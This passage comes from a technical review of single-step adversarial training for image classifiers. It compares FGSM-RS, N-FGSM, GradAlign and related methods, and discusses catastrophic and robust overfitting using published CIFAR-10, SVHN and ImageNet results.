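| Plain FGSM, α = 7/255 | 7.0 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS, α = 10/255 | 7.1 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

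The last two rows show nearly the same robustness, so randomness is not necessary to reach this level. But early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before any collapse, so the table compares how robust the networks became and does not measure how reliably each method trains.

Shorter perturbations probably account for part of the random start's benefit, but length alone does not seem to determine when training collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, without early stopping, plain FGSM worked only up to a radius of 6/255, while FGSM-RS worked up to 9/255 and failed at 10/255. A step of 7/255 from the original image is the same attack as plain FGSM at a radius of 7/255, which is above plain FGSM's limit. By Lemma 1, FGSM-RS perturbations have a root mean square change of 8.0/255 at a radius of 9/255 and 8.9/255 at 10/255, so plain FGSM fails at a shorter length than FGSM-RS does.

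Wong's MNIST experiment also fits poorly with the idea that the random start helps by shortening the perturbations. The networks trained with FGSM-RS were more robust than those trained with R+FGSM, but they had trained on longer perturbations. The mean squared change per pixel is 2ε²/3 for FGSM-RS with a full step and ε²/2 for R+FGSM. This is only a rough check, because it ignores the clipping of pixel values at black and white.

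### Collapse and recovery within a few batches

Li and colleagues compared a successful 30-epoch FGSM-RS run with one that collapsed around epoch 26, testing both networks every 10 batches during the last five epochs. The successful run had looked smooth with one test per epoch, but the more frequent tests showed that its robust accuracy had also dropped suddenly, then recovered almost at once.

They concluded that FGSM-RS succeeds by recovering from collapses rather than avoiding them. As in R+FGSM, the random step can move the attack away from a misleading gradient at the original image, and a few batches of effective adversarial examples then restore robustness. The random step does not always succeed, so a long enough run eventually collapses permanently.

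To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network with plain FGSM, without the random start. They checked its accuracy under PGD every 20 batches and, whenever that accuracy fell sharply, switched to PGD training for a few batches to help it recover. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. On the same schedule, FGSM-RS without the PGD batches collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, or 38 epochs.

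The experiment shows that a collapsed network is easy to repair and that plain FGSM training can work if the network is repaired after it collapses. The random start may not repair networks in the same way, since the experiment used PGD, a much stronger attack, for the repairs. The detailed look at a successful run covers only one network, so it is unclear how many successful runs go through hidden collapses.

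In another run, Li and colleagues combined the random start with the PGD repairs and saw far fewer collapses than with plain FGSM. They took this as a sign that the random start also makes collapses rarer. But their checks could have missed collapses that lasted only a few batches, so faster recovery could also explain the lower count.

Later work supports the idea that the collapsed state is shallow. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took FGSM-RS networks that had collapsed at 16/255 and trained all their layers on clean images for one epoch. After adversarial training resumed, all three runs ended stable, with about 22% accuracy under 50-step PGD instead of zero, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. Since clean images contain no attack, a network can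 leave the collapsed state without seeing any effective adversarial examples. This makes recovery more plausible, but it also means that recovery need not happen in the way Li and colleagues proposed.

### A smoother problem for the attack

In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured how much the attack raised the loss at each step of training. With a random start, it raised the loss about as much as in standard adversarial training, though it occasionally failed. Without a random start, the attacked images had a lower loss than the originals.

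When an attack lowers the loss, its step has gone past the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the loss changes. A smaller step would avoid this, but a one-step attack would then never train the network on perturbations as large as those it will face in testing.

Chen and colleagues compared the random start to randomised smoothing, a technique from optimisation. It replaces a bumpy function with its average over random shifts of the input. The average changes more gradually, so an optimiser can take longer steps without overshooting. In adversarial training, the attack would then solve

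$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta+\varepsilon\xi,\, y)\big], \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1,1),$$

while keeping the whole perturbation δ + εξ inside the ball. Drawing a single ξ instead of averaging over many, and taking a single gradient step, gives FGSM-RS.

They supported this by measuring the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, H above, which gives the strongest curvature in any direction. During most of training, it was smaller at randomly shifted images than at the originals. They trained the network with a related one-step method that penalises differences between its outputs on clean and attacked images.

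A single random start smooths the loss only weakly, though, because the gradient at one point is still a gradient of the original bumpy loss. Only an average over several points would follow the smoothed loss. MultiGrad comes closer by measuring the gradient at three random points for each image. In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it had 40.11% robust accuracy at radius 10/255 and 33.87% at 12/255, while FGSM-RS collapsed at both. We would expect this result if smoothing helps, but MultiGrad needs twice as many backward passes as FGSM-RS, and de Jorge and colleagues did not run it to test this explanation.

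Relying on one draw could also explain why the random start is unreliable. Chen and colleagues trained FGSM-RS ten times with a piecewise schedule. The best network had 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.11% because many runs failed. If even one network had scored 0%, the average would have been at most 41.67%, so the scores probably come from checkpoints saved before the runs failed.

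Chen and colleagues argued that their explanation includes the one based on length. A loss that is nearly linear is also smooth, and a shorter step is less likely to overshoot. But the two explanations lead to different predictions for larger noise.

### Larger noise as a test

If the random start works by smoothing the loss, varying the perturbations, or helping the attack escape a misleading gradient, more noise should help. If it works by shortening the perturbation, noise that lengthens it should hurt. Experiments with FGSM-RS cannot distinguish these explanations, because it clips every perturbation to stay inside the ε-ball.

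N-FGSM can produce longer perturbations than plain FGSM because it draws noise from up to twice the radius and does not clip the result. For noise between −k and k followed by a full step of α, de Jorge and colleagues calculated a mean squared change per pixel of k²/3 + α². At their usual settings of k = 16/255 and α = 8/255, the root mean square change is 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. If the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than plain FGSM.

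It did not. The table gives results from de Jorge et al. on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three seeds, for several combinations of noise and step without clipping. The lengths come from their formula.

| Noise range | Step | Root mean square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| ±4 | 8 | 8.3 | 47.93% |
| ±8 | 8 | 9.2 | 48.16% |
| ±16 | 8 | 12.2 | 48.12% |
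| ±4 | 10 | 10.3 | 0.00% |
| ±8 | 10 | 11.0 | 49.68% |
| ±16 | 10 | 13.6 | 49.77% |

Adding a little noise to plain FGSM made the perturbation longer and prevented the collapse. Of the three combinations with a step of 10, only the one with the shortest perturbations collapsed. But plain FGSM with a larger step and no noise also collapsed, so a longer perturbation does not help by itself. In these runs, the outcome depended on whether there was enough noise for the step size. The kind of noise hardly mattered, as Gaussian noise with the same spread gave almost identical results.

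The length of the perturbation does not explain why the random start helps, even if we measure it from the randomly shifted image. Lemma 1 measures it from the original image, but the attack takes the gradient at the shifted image, so the linear approximation only has to hold from there. Measured from the shifted image, the root mean square change is 7.6 for FGSM-RS after clipping, but it is exactly 8 for both plain FGSM and N-FGSM, and only plain FGSM collapses.

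Shortening the perturbation is therefore one way to make FGSM training more stable, but noise must also help in some other way. The evidence still supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's broader diagnosis that collapse occurs with a loss that is no longer close to linear near the images. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface was nearly linear at the end of N-FGSM training but badly distorted after FGSM and FGSM-RS had collapsed.

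### Noise in the training images

The random start changes where the attack computes its gradient and also leaves some noise in the images used for the weight update. Training on noisy images could make the network smoother. De Jorge and colleagues linked their result to earlier theory in which added noise acts as a penalty on functions that change too quickly.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, tested this with a method almost identical to N-FGSM. They added noise to each image, then ran plain FGSM on the noisy image. At 16/255, this gave 29.40% robust accuracy, while three other ways of varying the training images, which cut out patches or blended images, all ended at 0%. Noise was also the only one of the four that kept the gradients at neighbouring points aligned. It did so even in training without an attack, which suggests that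 it acts on the network directly.

A very small network shows how this could work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one layer of four filters using plain FGSM at 10/255. After it collapsed, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine-grained noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment between neighbouring gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy training images, and no such filter appeared. Presumably, amplifying the noise in these images would make predictions worse, so training would suppress such a filter. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

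Niu and colleagues also added a random start on top of the noisy images. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.16% to 46.36%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.54% to 82.38%. The same happened at 16/255, as one would expect from a weaker attack. Once the images contain enough noise, a random start inside the clipped budget seems only to use up part of that budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no benefit from a random start in PGD training and left it out. PGD already handles a curved loss by taking several steps.

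FGSM-RS with α = 2ε nearly separates the effect of noise in the images from the effect of where the attack measures its gradient. At that step size, only the gradient's location is still random, and the networks collapse anyway, so a random location was not enough to prevent collapse. This is not a clean comparison, because the larger step also moves the final image farther from the shifted one, raising the root mean square distance from 7.6 to 9.2. Supporters of the smoothing explanation could reasonably attribute the collapse to overshooting.

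### How the explanations fit together

The recovery explanation is compatible with any of the others, because it describes what happens after a collapse but not why the next attack works better. Shorter perturbations, a smoother attack problem and noisy training images all keep the linear approximation accurate, and FGSM-RS may benefit from all three. The idea that a network must see every value a pixel can take is the hardest to defend on CIFAR-10, where the PGD network trained only on corners is evidence against it. It remains possible on MNIST, where a uniform start worked far better than R+FGSM's two-valued one.

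All four explanations imply that a random start should make collapse less likely. The ImageNet run at 6/255 seemed to count against them, because FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues later got the opposite result at the same radius, with plain FGSM ending at 0.08% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS at 16.49%. Unlike the other two groups, they did not resize the images during training, but the reversal still makes the earlier result look more like chance.

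### Later evidence about the starting point

Later methods have moved away from purely random starts. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, and proposes starting from perturbations computed earlier in training. Pan and Yao classify this as an informed start, a type that followed the random start and N-FGSM's wider noise. However, in Zhao's experiments at 16/255, a method that starts from an average of the perturbations of earlier epochs collapsed in all three runs.

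Other recent methods change the gradient step. *SORA* describes a 2025 method that sets the step for each image according to how closely the random noise matches the gradient's direction. This fits de Jorge's finding that the noise and the step have to suit each other.

The main method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), ℓᵖ-FGSM, uses no noise and replaces the sign step with one that moves pixels less if their gradients are small. A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 tested this step and the ordinary FGSM step in the same recipe, with a noisy start and a consistency term. The ℓᵖ version had 49.62 ± 0.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the FGSM version collapsed on one of three seeds and averaged 45.96 ± 5.85%. The noisy start was therefore not enough to make FGSM reliable, and the difference came from the shape of the step.

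Zhao and colleagues studied the collapse using ideas from research on backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a network predict a chosen class. They argue that the perturbations of a collapsed network contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the network learns to classify by this pattern instead of by the image. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar effect, called label leaking, in 2016. When Zhao and colleagues penalised perturbations that looked alike within a class, FGSM-RS no longer collapsed at 16/255.

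They blame the patterns on the narrow range of directions a single step can take, which brings back a form of the diversity explanation. Their measurements only partly support this. Perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more alike.

If a collapsed network uses such patterns, random noise might help by blurring them. Zhao and colleagues report a related effect in "unlearnable" data, which consists of training images with small patterns added to stop networks from learning anything useful. A ResNet-18 trained on one such dataset classified 13.58% of clean images correctly, and adding uniform noise to the training images raised this to 94.22%. However, those patterns differed from image to image, while the ones in a collapsed network are shared across a class, which may make them harder to blur.

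## How much do step size and perturbation size matter?

FGSM-RS produces the most robust models when its step size is slightly below the point where training fails. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 with step sizes α from 1/255 to 16/255, using 30 epochs and three seeds for each. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 but was 0% above 11/255.

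### The step-size sweep

Wong and colleagues published exact accuracies for three of the step sizes. In the table below, the second column gives the share of pixels on the edge of the ball and the third gives the average move in the attack direction, both calculated from the formulas.

| Step size | Pixels on the edge | Average move | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50% | 6.0/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
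| 10/255 | 62.5% | 6.9/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 8.0/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Robustness rises with step size up to 10/255, as expected from a stronger attack. With a step of 1/255, the perturbation is nearly all noise, and noise alone gives little robustness. Each increase in step size also helps less, because clipping removes more of the step. Going from 10/255 to 11/255 moves each pixel only 0.3/255 further on average, so larger steps would have helped little even if training had stayed stable.

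The collapsed network has the highest clean accuracy of the three, so choosing the step size by clean accuracy would have selected the network with no robustness.

The sweep measured robustness on the test images, so its best score is slightly inflated. The bias seems small, because other groups that used the 10/255 step got between 45.1% and 46.1% with the same kind of network.

### A step of twice the radius

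At α = 2ε, every pixel ends on the edge of the ball wherever it starts, so the perturbation reduces to

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big).$$

This is plain FGSM with the gradient taken at the shifted image x + η. If the loss were linear inside the ball, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the two attacks would be identical, so it is not very surprising that both gave 0% robust accuracy.

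Wong and colleagues argued that a large step makes the network overfit to the boundary of the ball. To study how this happens, Huang and colleagues sorted the training images by gradient size and raised the step size to 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss surface became distorted first around the tenth of the images with the largest gradients, where the loss was highest in the middle of the ball. They also trained on subsets of the images. No subset caused a collapse at a step size of 10/255, but as the step size grew, the subsets with large gradients caused one first.

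A collapsed network can be more vulnerable to a small FGSM step than to a large one. *SORA* describes a collapsed network trained at 8/255 whose accuracy stayed high under a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply under a step of 2/255.

### The working range of radii

The recommended step is 1.25 times the radius, so it grows with the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with this rule at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255, using five seeds and 30 epochs. The random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%.

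The two sweeps give similar limits on the step size. At a radius of 8/255, training failed with steps above 11/255. At a radius of 9/255, it worked with a step of 11.25/255, and at 10/255 it failed with a step of 12.5/255. These results are consistent with a limit between 11/255 and 12/255, at least for this network and about this much noise.

Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness at larger radii, but less than multi-step training achieves. At 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10. Early stopping was unnecessary for PGD-10, which reached 33.24% when trained to the end.

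De Jorge and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at even-numbered radii, with three seeds. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the training radius and includes their own method, N-FGSM.

| Radius | Plain FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 78.64% | 79.43% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 67.11% | 66.12% | 67.09% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.62% | 58.85% |
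| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% |

Where plain FGSM works, the random start slightly reduces robustness, by 0.7 points at 2/255 and 1.5 points at 6/255, because it weakens the attack. Clean accuracy rises by about as much. Plain FGSM does not collapse on this network up to 6/255, so the random start is not needed to prevent collapse in that range.

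Two-step training also becomes unreliable at large radii. PGD-2 takes two steps, each half as long as the radius. On CIFAR-10 it worked up to a radius of 12/255 but became unreliable at 14/255, where each step is 7/255 long. Plain FGSM also first fails at that step length. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, both methods first broke down at a step of 4/255. The match is looser on CIFAR-100, where PGD-2 tolerated steps of 6/255 and plain FGSM did not. The length of each gradient step seems to matter more for collapse than the total size of the perturbation.

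### Other datasets and larger networks

The limit of 9/255 applies to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it is lower in most other settings. The next table gives the smallest radius at which training broke down in some or all of de Jorge's runs.

| Dataset and network | Plain FGSM | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
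| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 4/255 | 6/255 |

With the random start, the failure occurred at a radius 2/255 larger in every row, which is one increment on this scale. The benefit is small, and FGSM-RS is safe at the usual radius of 8/255 only in the first row.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained on SVHN for 15 epochs, increasing the radius gradually over the first five. All their methods performed about equally up to 4/255. At 8/255, FGSM-RS ended at 0.00% robust accuracy in all five runs, while PGD-10 reached 52.08%. The collapsed networks were again more accurate on clean images, at 95.38% against 91.92% for PGD-10.

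Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, kept 24.29% accuracy under 50-step PGD, whereas all three of de Jorge's runs failed. But Huang's wide networks collapsed on both CIFAR datasets. The disagreement suggests that 8/255 is so close to the limit that ordinary differences in training setup can decide whether training succeeds.

Architecture can also raise the limit. On VGG-16, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, plain FGSM with no random start reached 44.00% at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255.

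### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

N-FGSM changes very little in the training loop. It adds noise to the image and takes one FGSM step from there, but it never clips the result back into the ball:

$$x' = x + \eta, \quad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-k, k), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

The default settings are a step size of α = ε and a noise size of k = 2ε. At a radius of 8/255, a pixel can therefore start up to 16/255 from its original value and end up to 24/255 from it during training. The test attack stays within 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues justify the larger training perturbations by treating the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, rather than part of the attack, so the attack's limit is measured from the noisy image.

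Clipping makes large amounts of noise counterproductive. With noise of ±8/255 and a step of 8/255, clipping to the perturbation ball leaves an average move of 6/255 in the attack direction. With noise of ±16/255 and the same step, the average falls to 4/255, because half the pixels overshoot the edge and lose part of their step. In experiments, clipping reduced robustness, and by more when the noise was stronger.

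We can also use their ablation to directly estimate the effect of clipping in FGSM-RS. All the rows below use noise of ±8/255 at a radius of 8/255. The first row comes from Wong and colleagues, and the others come from de Jorge and colleagues.

| Step | Clipping | Average move | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Yes | 6.0/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| 6/255 | No | 6.0/255 | 85.03% | 44.44% |
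| 10/255 | Yes | 6.9/255 | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| 8/255 | No | 8.0/255 | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| 10/255 | No | 10.0/255 | 77.32% | 49.68% |

The average distance that the method moves an input predicts both clean and robust accuracy well, with or without clipping. A clipped step of 8/255 gives almost the same accuracies as an unclipped step of 6/255, and the results for a clipped step of 10/255 also fit between those of the unclipped steps on either side, as expected. Clipping therefore acts like a shorter step, which lowers robustness and raises clean accuracy.

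Clipping doesn't seem to make longer steps safer. With noise of ±8/255, training works with a step of 10/255 and collapses with one of 12/255, with or without clipping. FGSM-RS therefore takes on the risk of a long step for only the benefit of a shorter one. The failure without clipping is also evidence against the idea that pixels piling up at the perturbation limit cause the collapse, since unclipped pixels end up spread over a range of distances.

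The amount of noise matters mainly for stability, because longer steps need more of it to avoid a collapse. With steps of 6/255 or 8/255, halving or doubling the noise changed robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Doubling the noise from ±8/255 to ±16/255 lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy by more than four points and added only 1.5 points of robustness, so de Jorge and colleagues kept α = ε as the default.

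N-FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 even at a radius of 24/255, although its robust accuracy there was only 15.3%. Its default noise and step size do not work in every setting. On SVHN at 12/255, the ResNet-18 needed noise of three times the radius. On wide networks, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and shorten the step for SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

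### Step sizes that adapt during training

Other methods adjust the step size during training. ATAS, from Huang and colleagues, takes shorter steps for images with large gradients. On a wide network at 8/255, it reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM-RS collapsed to 0%. *SORA* estimates the curvature of the loss from gradients that training already computes, and shortens the step when the curvature is high. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue microscope images, it reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, against 1.90% for N-FGSM.

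### Choosing a setting

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the recommended step of 10/255 is well supported for runs of about 30 epochs. A shorter step is safer for a user who is unsure, because raising the step to 12/255 loses all the robustness, while lowering it to 8/255 loses two points of robustness and gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

Shortening the step may not prevent collapse on a wide network. Huang and colleagues report a fixed step of 8/255 for FGSM-RS in their wide-network comparison, and training still collapsed. Adapting the step to each image avoided the collapse even though the average step was longer, at 10.8/255, so long steps on the most sensitive images are probably the cause.

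The choice matters less at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, plain FGSM, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM all train reliably at radii up to 6/255, and they differ mainly in how they trade robustness for clean accuracy. Training is also reliable at the usual ImageNet radii of 2/255 and 4/255. On SVHN, FGSM-RS trains reliably only up to about 4/255.

FGSM-RS is a poor choice above 9/255 on any of these datasets, and it is unreliable at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 or with a wide network. N-FGSM is the simplest replacement and takes the same time. This holds even at 8/255 on a ResNet-18, where N-FGSM is two points more robust than FGSM-RS but 3.5 points less accurate on clean images.

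Training FGSM-RS at a larger radius than the target, as a safety margin, reduces its robustness. When De Jorge and colleagues raised the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 and still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to zero. With N-FGSM, the same change raised robust accuracy by two percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by nine.

None of these ranges carries over safely to a new kind of image. *SORA* searched for better settings of the older fast methods on PathMNIST but found none that worked well both there and on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

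## What happens when training runs longer?

FGSM-RS tends to collapse permanently if training runs long enough. Wong and colleagues' successful CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 15 to 30 epochs, on a cyclic schedule whose learning rate falls to zero at the end. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such a schedule can act as implicit early stopping, ending training before a collapse happens. They were explaining why two-step PGD training worked for them and collapsed for another group, but the same reasoning applies to FGSM-RS.

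### Twenty-five long runs

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM-RS and the 100-epoch piecewise schedule they had used for PGD, with learning rate cuts at epochs 50 and 75. They repeated this with 25 random seeds and stopped each run when it collapsed, and no run got past epoch 70.

All 25 runs collapsed by epoch 70, which is unlikely to be bad luck. If each run collapses by then with probability p, all 25 do so with probability p²⁵, which is below 5% unless p is at least 0.89. This suggests that at least about nine in ten runs fail on this schedule.

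Runs that collapsed before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50 were never as robust as networks trained on the short cyclic schedule. Runs that got past the cut without collapsing were consistently more robust than those networks until they collapsed too. The short schedule therefore protects FGSM-RS from collapse but also makes it somewhat less robust than it could be.

Li and colleagues' FGSM-RS with PGD repairs can use the long schedule, so its results give an idea of how much difference the extra training makes. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over five runs.

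| Dataset and network | FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | Repaired FGSM-RS, long schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.14% | 48.43% | 2.29 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 46.36% | 51.01% | 4.65 points |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 27.50% | 28.61% | 1.11 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 19.96% | 20.05% | 0.09 points |

The gain is largest for the wide network on CIFAR-10 and too small to matter on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the gain may come from the PGD batches instead of the extra epochs.

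Short runs can also collapse, as one of Li's 30-epoch runs did at about epoch 26. It is hard to say how common this is. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five 30-epoch runs at 8/255 all finished without a collapse, and so did three by de Jorge and colleagues. But even if 31% of runs collapsed, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapses in eight runs.

### A run that collapsed twice

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a network with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the usual radius of 8/255 and step of 10/255. They measured its accuracy on the training images under PGD-7. This accuracy collapsed at epoch 22, recovered at about epoch 45 and held until about epoch 71, then collapsed again and never recovered.

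This run would have looked like a failure if it had ended at epoch 30, but like a success at epoch 60. The first collapse lasted more than 20 epochs, whereas Li and colleagues had seen a network recover within a few batches. Evidently, a network can still recover without intervention after many epochs with no robustness.

To see what changed during a collapse, Kim and colleagues looked at the straight line from each image to its FGSM version. They took the images that the network classified correctly at both ends and tested 100 points along each line. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassified at any point in between.

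Distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as robustness fell. It disappeared when robustness recovered and returned with the final collapse. Distortion stayed at zero throughout training for two multi-step methods. The collapsed network thus had the same weakness to short steps that *SORA* describes.

The second collapse began partway through epoch 71. This is close to the limit in Li's experiment and to the epoch at which *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* reports a collapse with a random start. I would not treat epoch 70 as a fixed threshold, because many of Li's runs failed much earlier. More generally, the random start delays the collapse. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that, over 100 epochs, several fast methods also mainly delay the collapse compared with plain FGSM and do not completely prevent it.

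### Why are later epochs riskier?

Li and colleagues propose that a network becomes better at overfitting to the one-step attack as training continues, especially when the learning rate is small. They also argue that FGSM-RS works because it recovers from collapses. If so, a longer run also has more chances for a recovery to fail.

The larger number of chances cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that every epoch carried the same risk of a permanent collapse. By the calculation above, at most about 11% of runs survive 70 epochs, so the share that survives 30 epochs would be at most

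$$0.113^{30/70} \approx 0.39.$$

The eight 30-epoch runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and by de Jorge and colleagues would then have had less than a one in a thousand chance of all surviving. The risk per epoch must therefore be higher in the long runs, either because it grows as training continues or because something about the long schedule raises it.

Training can collapse even when the learning rate is not low. In Li's long runs the rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 50, and some runs had already collapsed by then. Low rates may still make a collapse more likely. All of the long runs had collapsed within 20 epochs of the first rate cut, and the short run that failed at epoch 26 did so when its rate had fallen from a peak of 0.2 to about 0.04.

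Plain FGSM collapsed at about epoch 23 of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch run, while the learning rate was falling. Pan trained it for 100 epochs with a single learning-rate cycle, and it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. If Pan kept the default settings of PyTorch's one-cycle schedule, the rate was still rising at that point. The number of epochs may therefore matter more to when plain FGSM collapses than whether the learning rate is rising or falling. The comparison is rough, though, because the two recipes also differed in other ways, such as label smoothing.

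A proper test would vary the number of epochs and the learning rate separately, with many seeds for each combination. Kim's single 200-epoch run cannot separate their effects. The closest test involves GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion added to plain FGSM training. It penalises the network when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions, which keeps the loss close to linear.

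Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255 and saw no collapse. De Jorge and colleagues tested GradAlign with the same kind of network and the same radius, but used a piecewise schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Training collapsed with the default penalty weight of 0.2, and they had to raise the weight to 0.632.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used cyclic schedules and normally set the weight to 0.2 at this radius. If they also did so in their longest runs, the main difference between the two experiments was the schedule. This suggests that the schedule itself matters, perhaps because a piecewise schedule spends many epochs at low learning rates. However, the two groups used different code, and GradAlign may respond to the schedule differently from FGSM-RS.

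### Robust overfitting

Long training can also reduce robustness without any collapse. Rice, Wong and Kolter, who had published the fast method a month earlier, called this problem robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, that had fallen to 48.6%.

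Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Ordinary training rarely has this problem. Accuracy on clean test images usually keeps improving or holds steady even after the network has memorised the training set, so people tend to train for as long as they can.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on every dataset they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies, with the final figures averaged over the last five epochs.

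| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best epoch. With this change alone, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better (56.8% against 56.6%). Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none improved much on early stopping. Only training with extra unlabelled images gave better networks at some epochs, though its results varied widely between epochs.

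Smoother learning-rate schedules did not help either. Robustness still declined, though more smoothly, and its peak was lower than with a sudden cut. This fits Li's finding that FGSM-RS runs outperformed the short cyclic ones if they got through the first cut without collapsing.

### How the two kinds of overfitting differ

In robust overfitting, the network continues to withstand PGD on its training images but gets worse on new ones. After a catastrophic collapse, it fails on both. In Kim's measurements on training images, networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD-7, while the FGSM-RS network lost its robustness even on these images.

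Rice and colleagues point out that FGSM-RS can suffer from either problem, and preventing one does not prevent the other. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs, the networks never collapsed, but they became slightly less robust on test images while their clean accuracy rose slightly.

De Jorge and colleagues found a much larger decline on the piecewise schedule, both with N-FGSM and with GradAlign at the higher penalty weight. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-50-10.

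| Method and schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, short | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| N-FGSM, long, best epoch | 80.80% | 48.48% |
| N-FGSM, long, final epoch | 83.18% | 36.56% |
| GradAlign, short | 81.90% | 48.14% |
| GradAlign, long, best epoch | 81.57% | 47.86% |
| GradAlign, long, final epoch | 84.13% | 36.17% |

Both methods lost about 12 points of accuracy between the best epoch and the last. A drop that large could come from a collapse followed by a partial recovery, so de Jorge and colleagues checked N-FGSM's accuracy throughout training. They found that it never collapsed, but the gap between accuracy on training images and on test images grew.

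Andriushchenko and Flammarion probably saw a smaller decline because their cyclic schedule reaches very low learning rates only near the end of training. A piecewise schedule keeps the learning rate low for many epochs, and in Rice's experiments the decline began soon after the first learning-rate cut.

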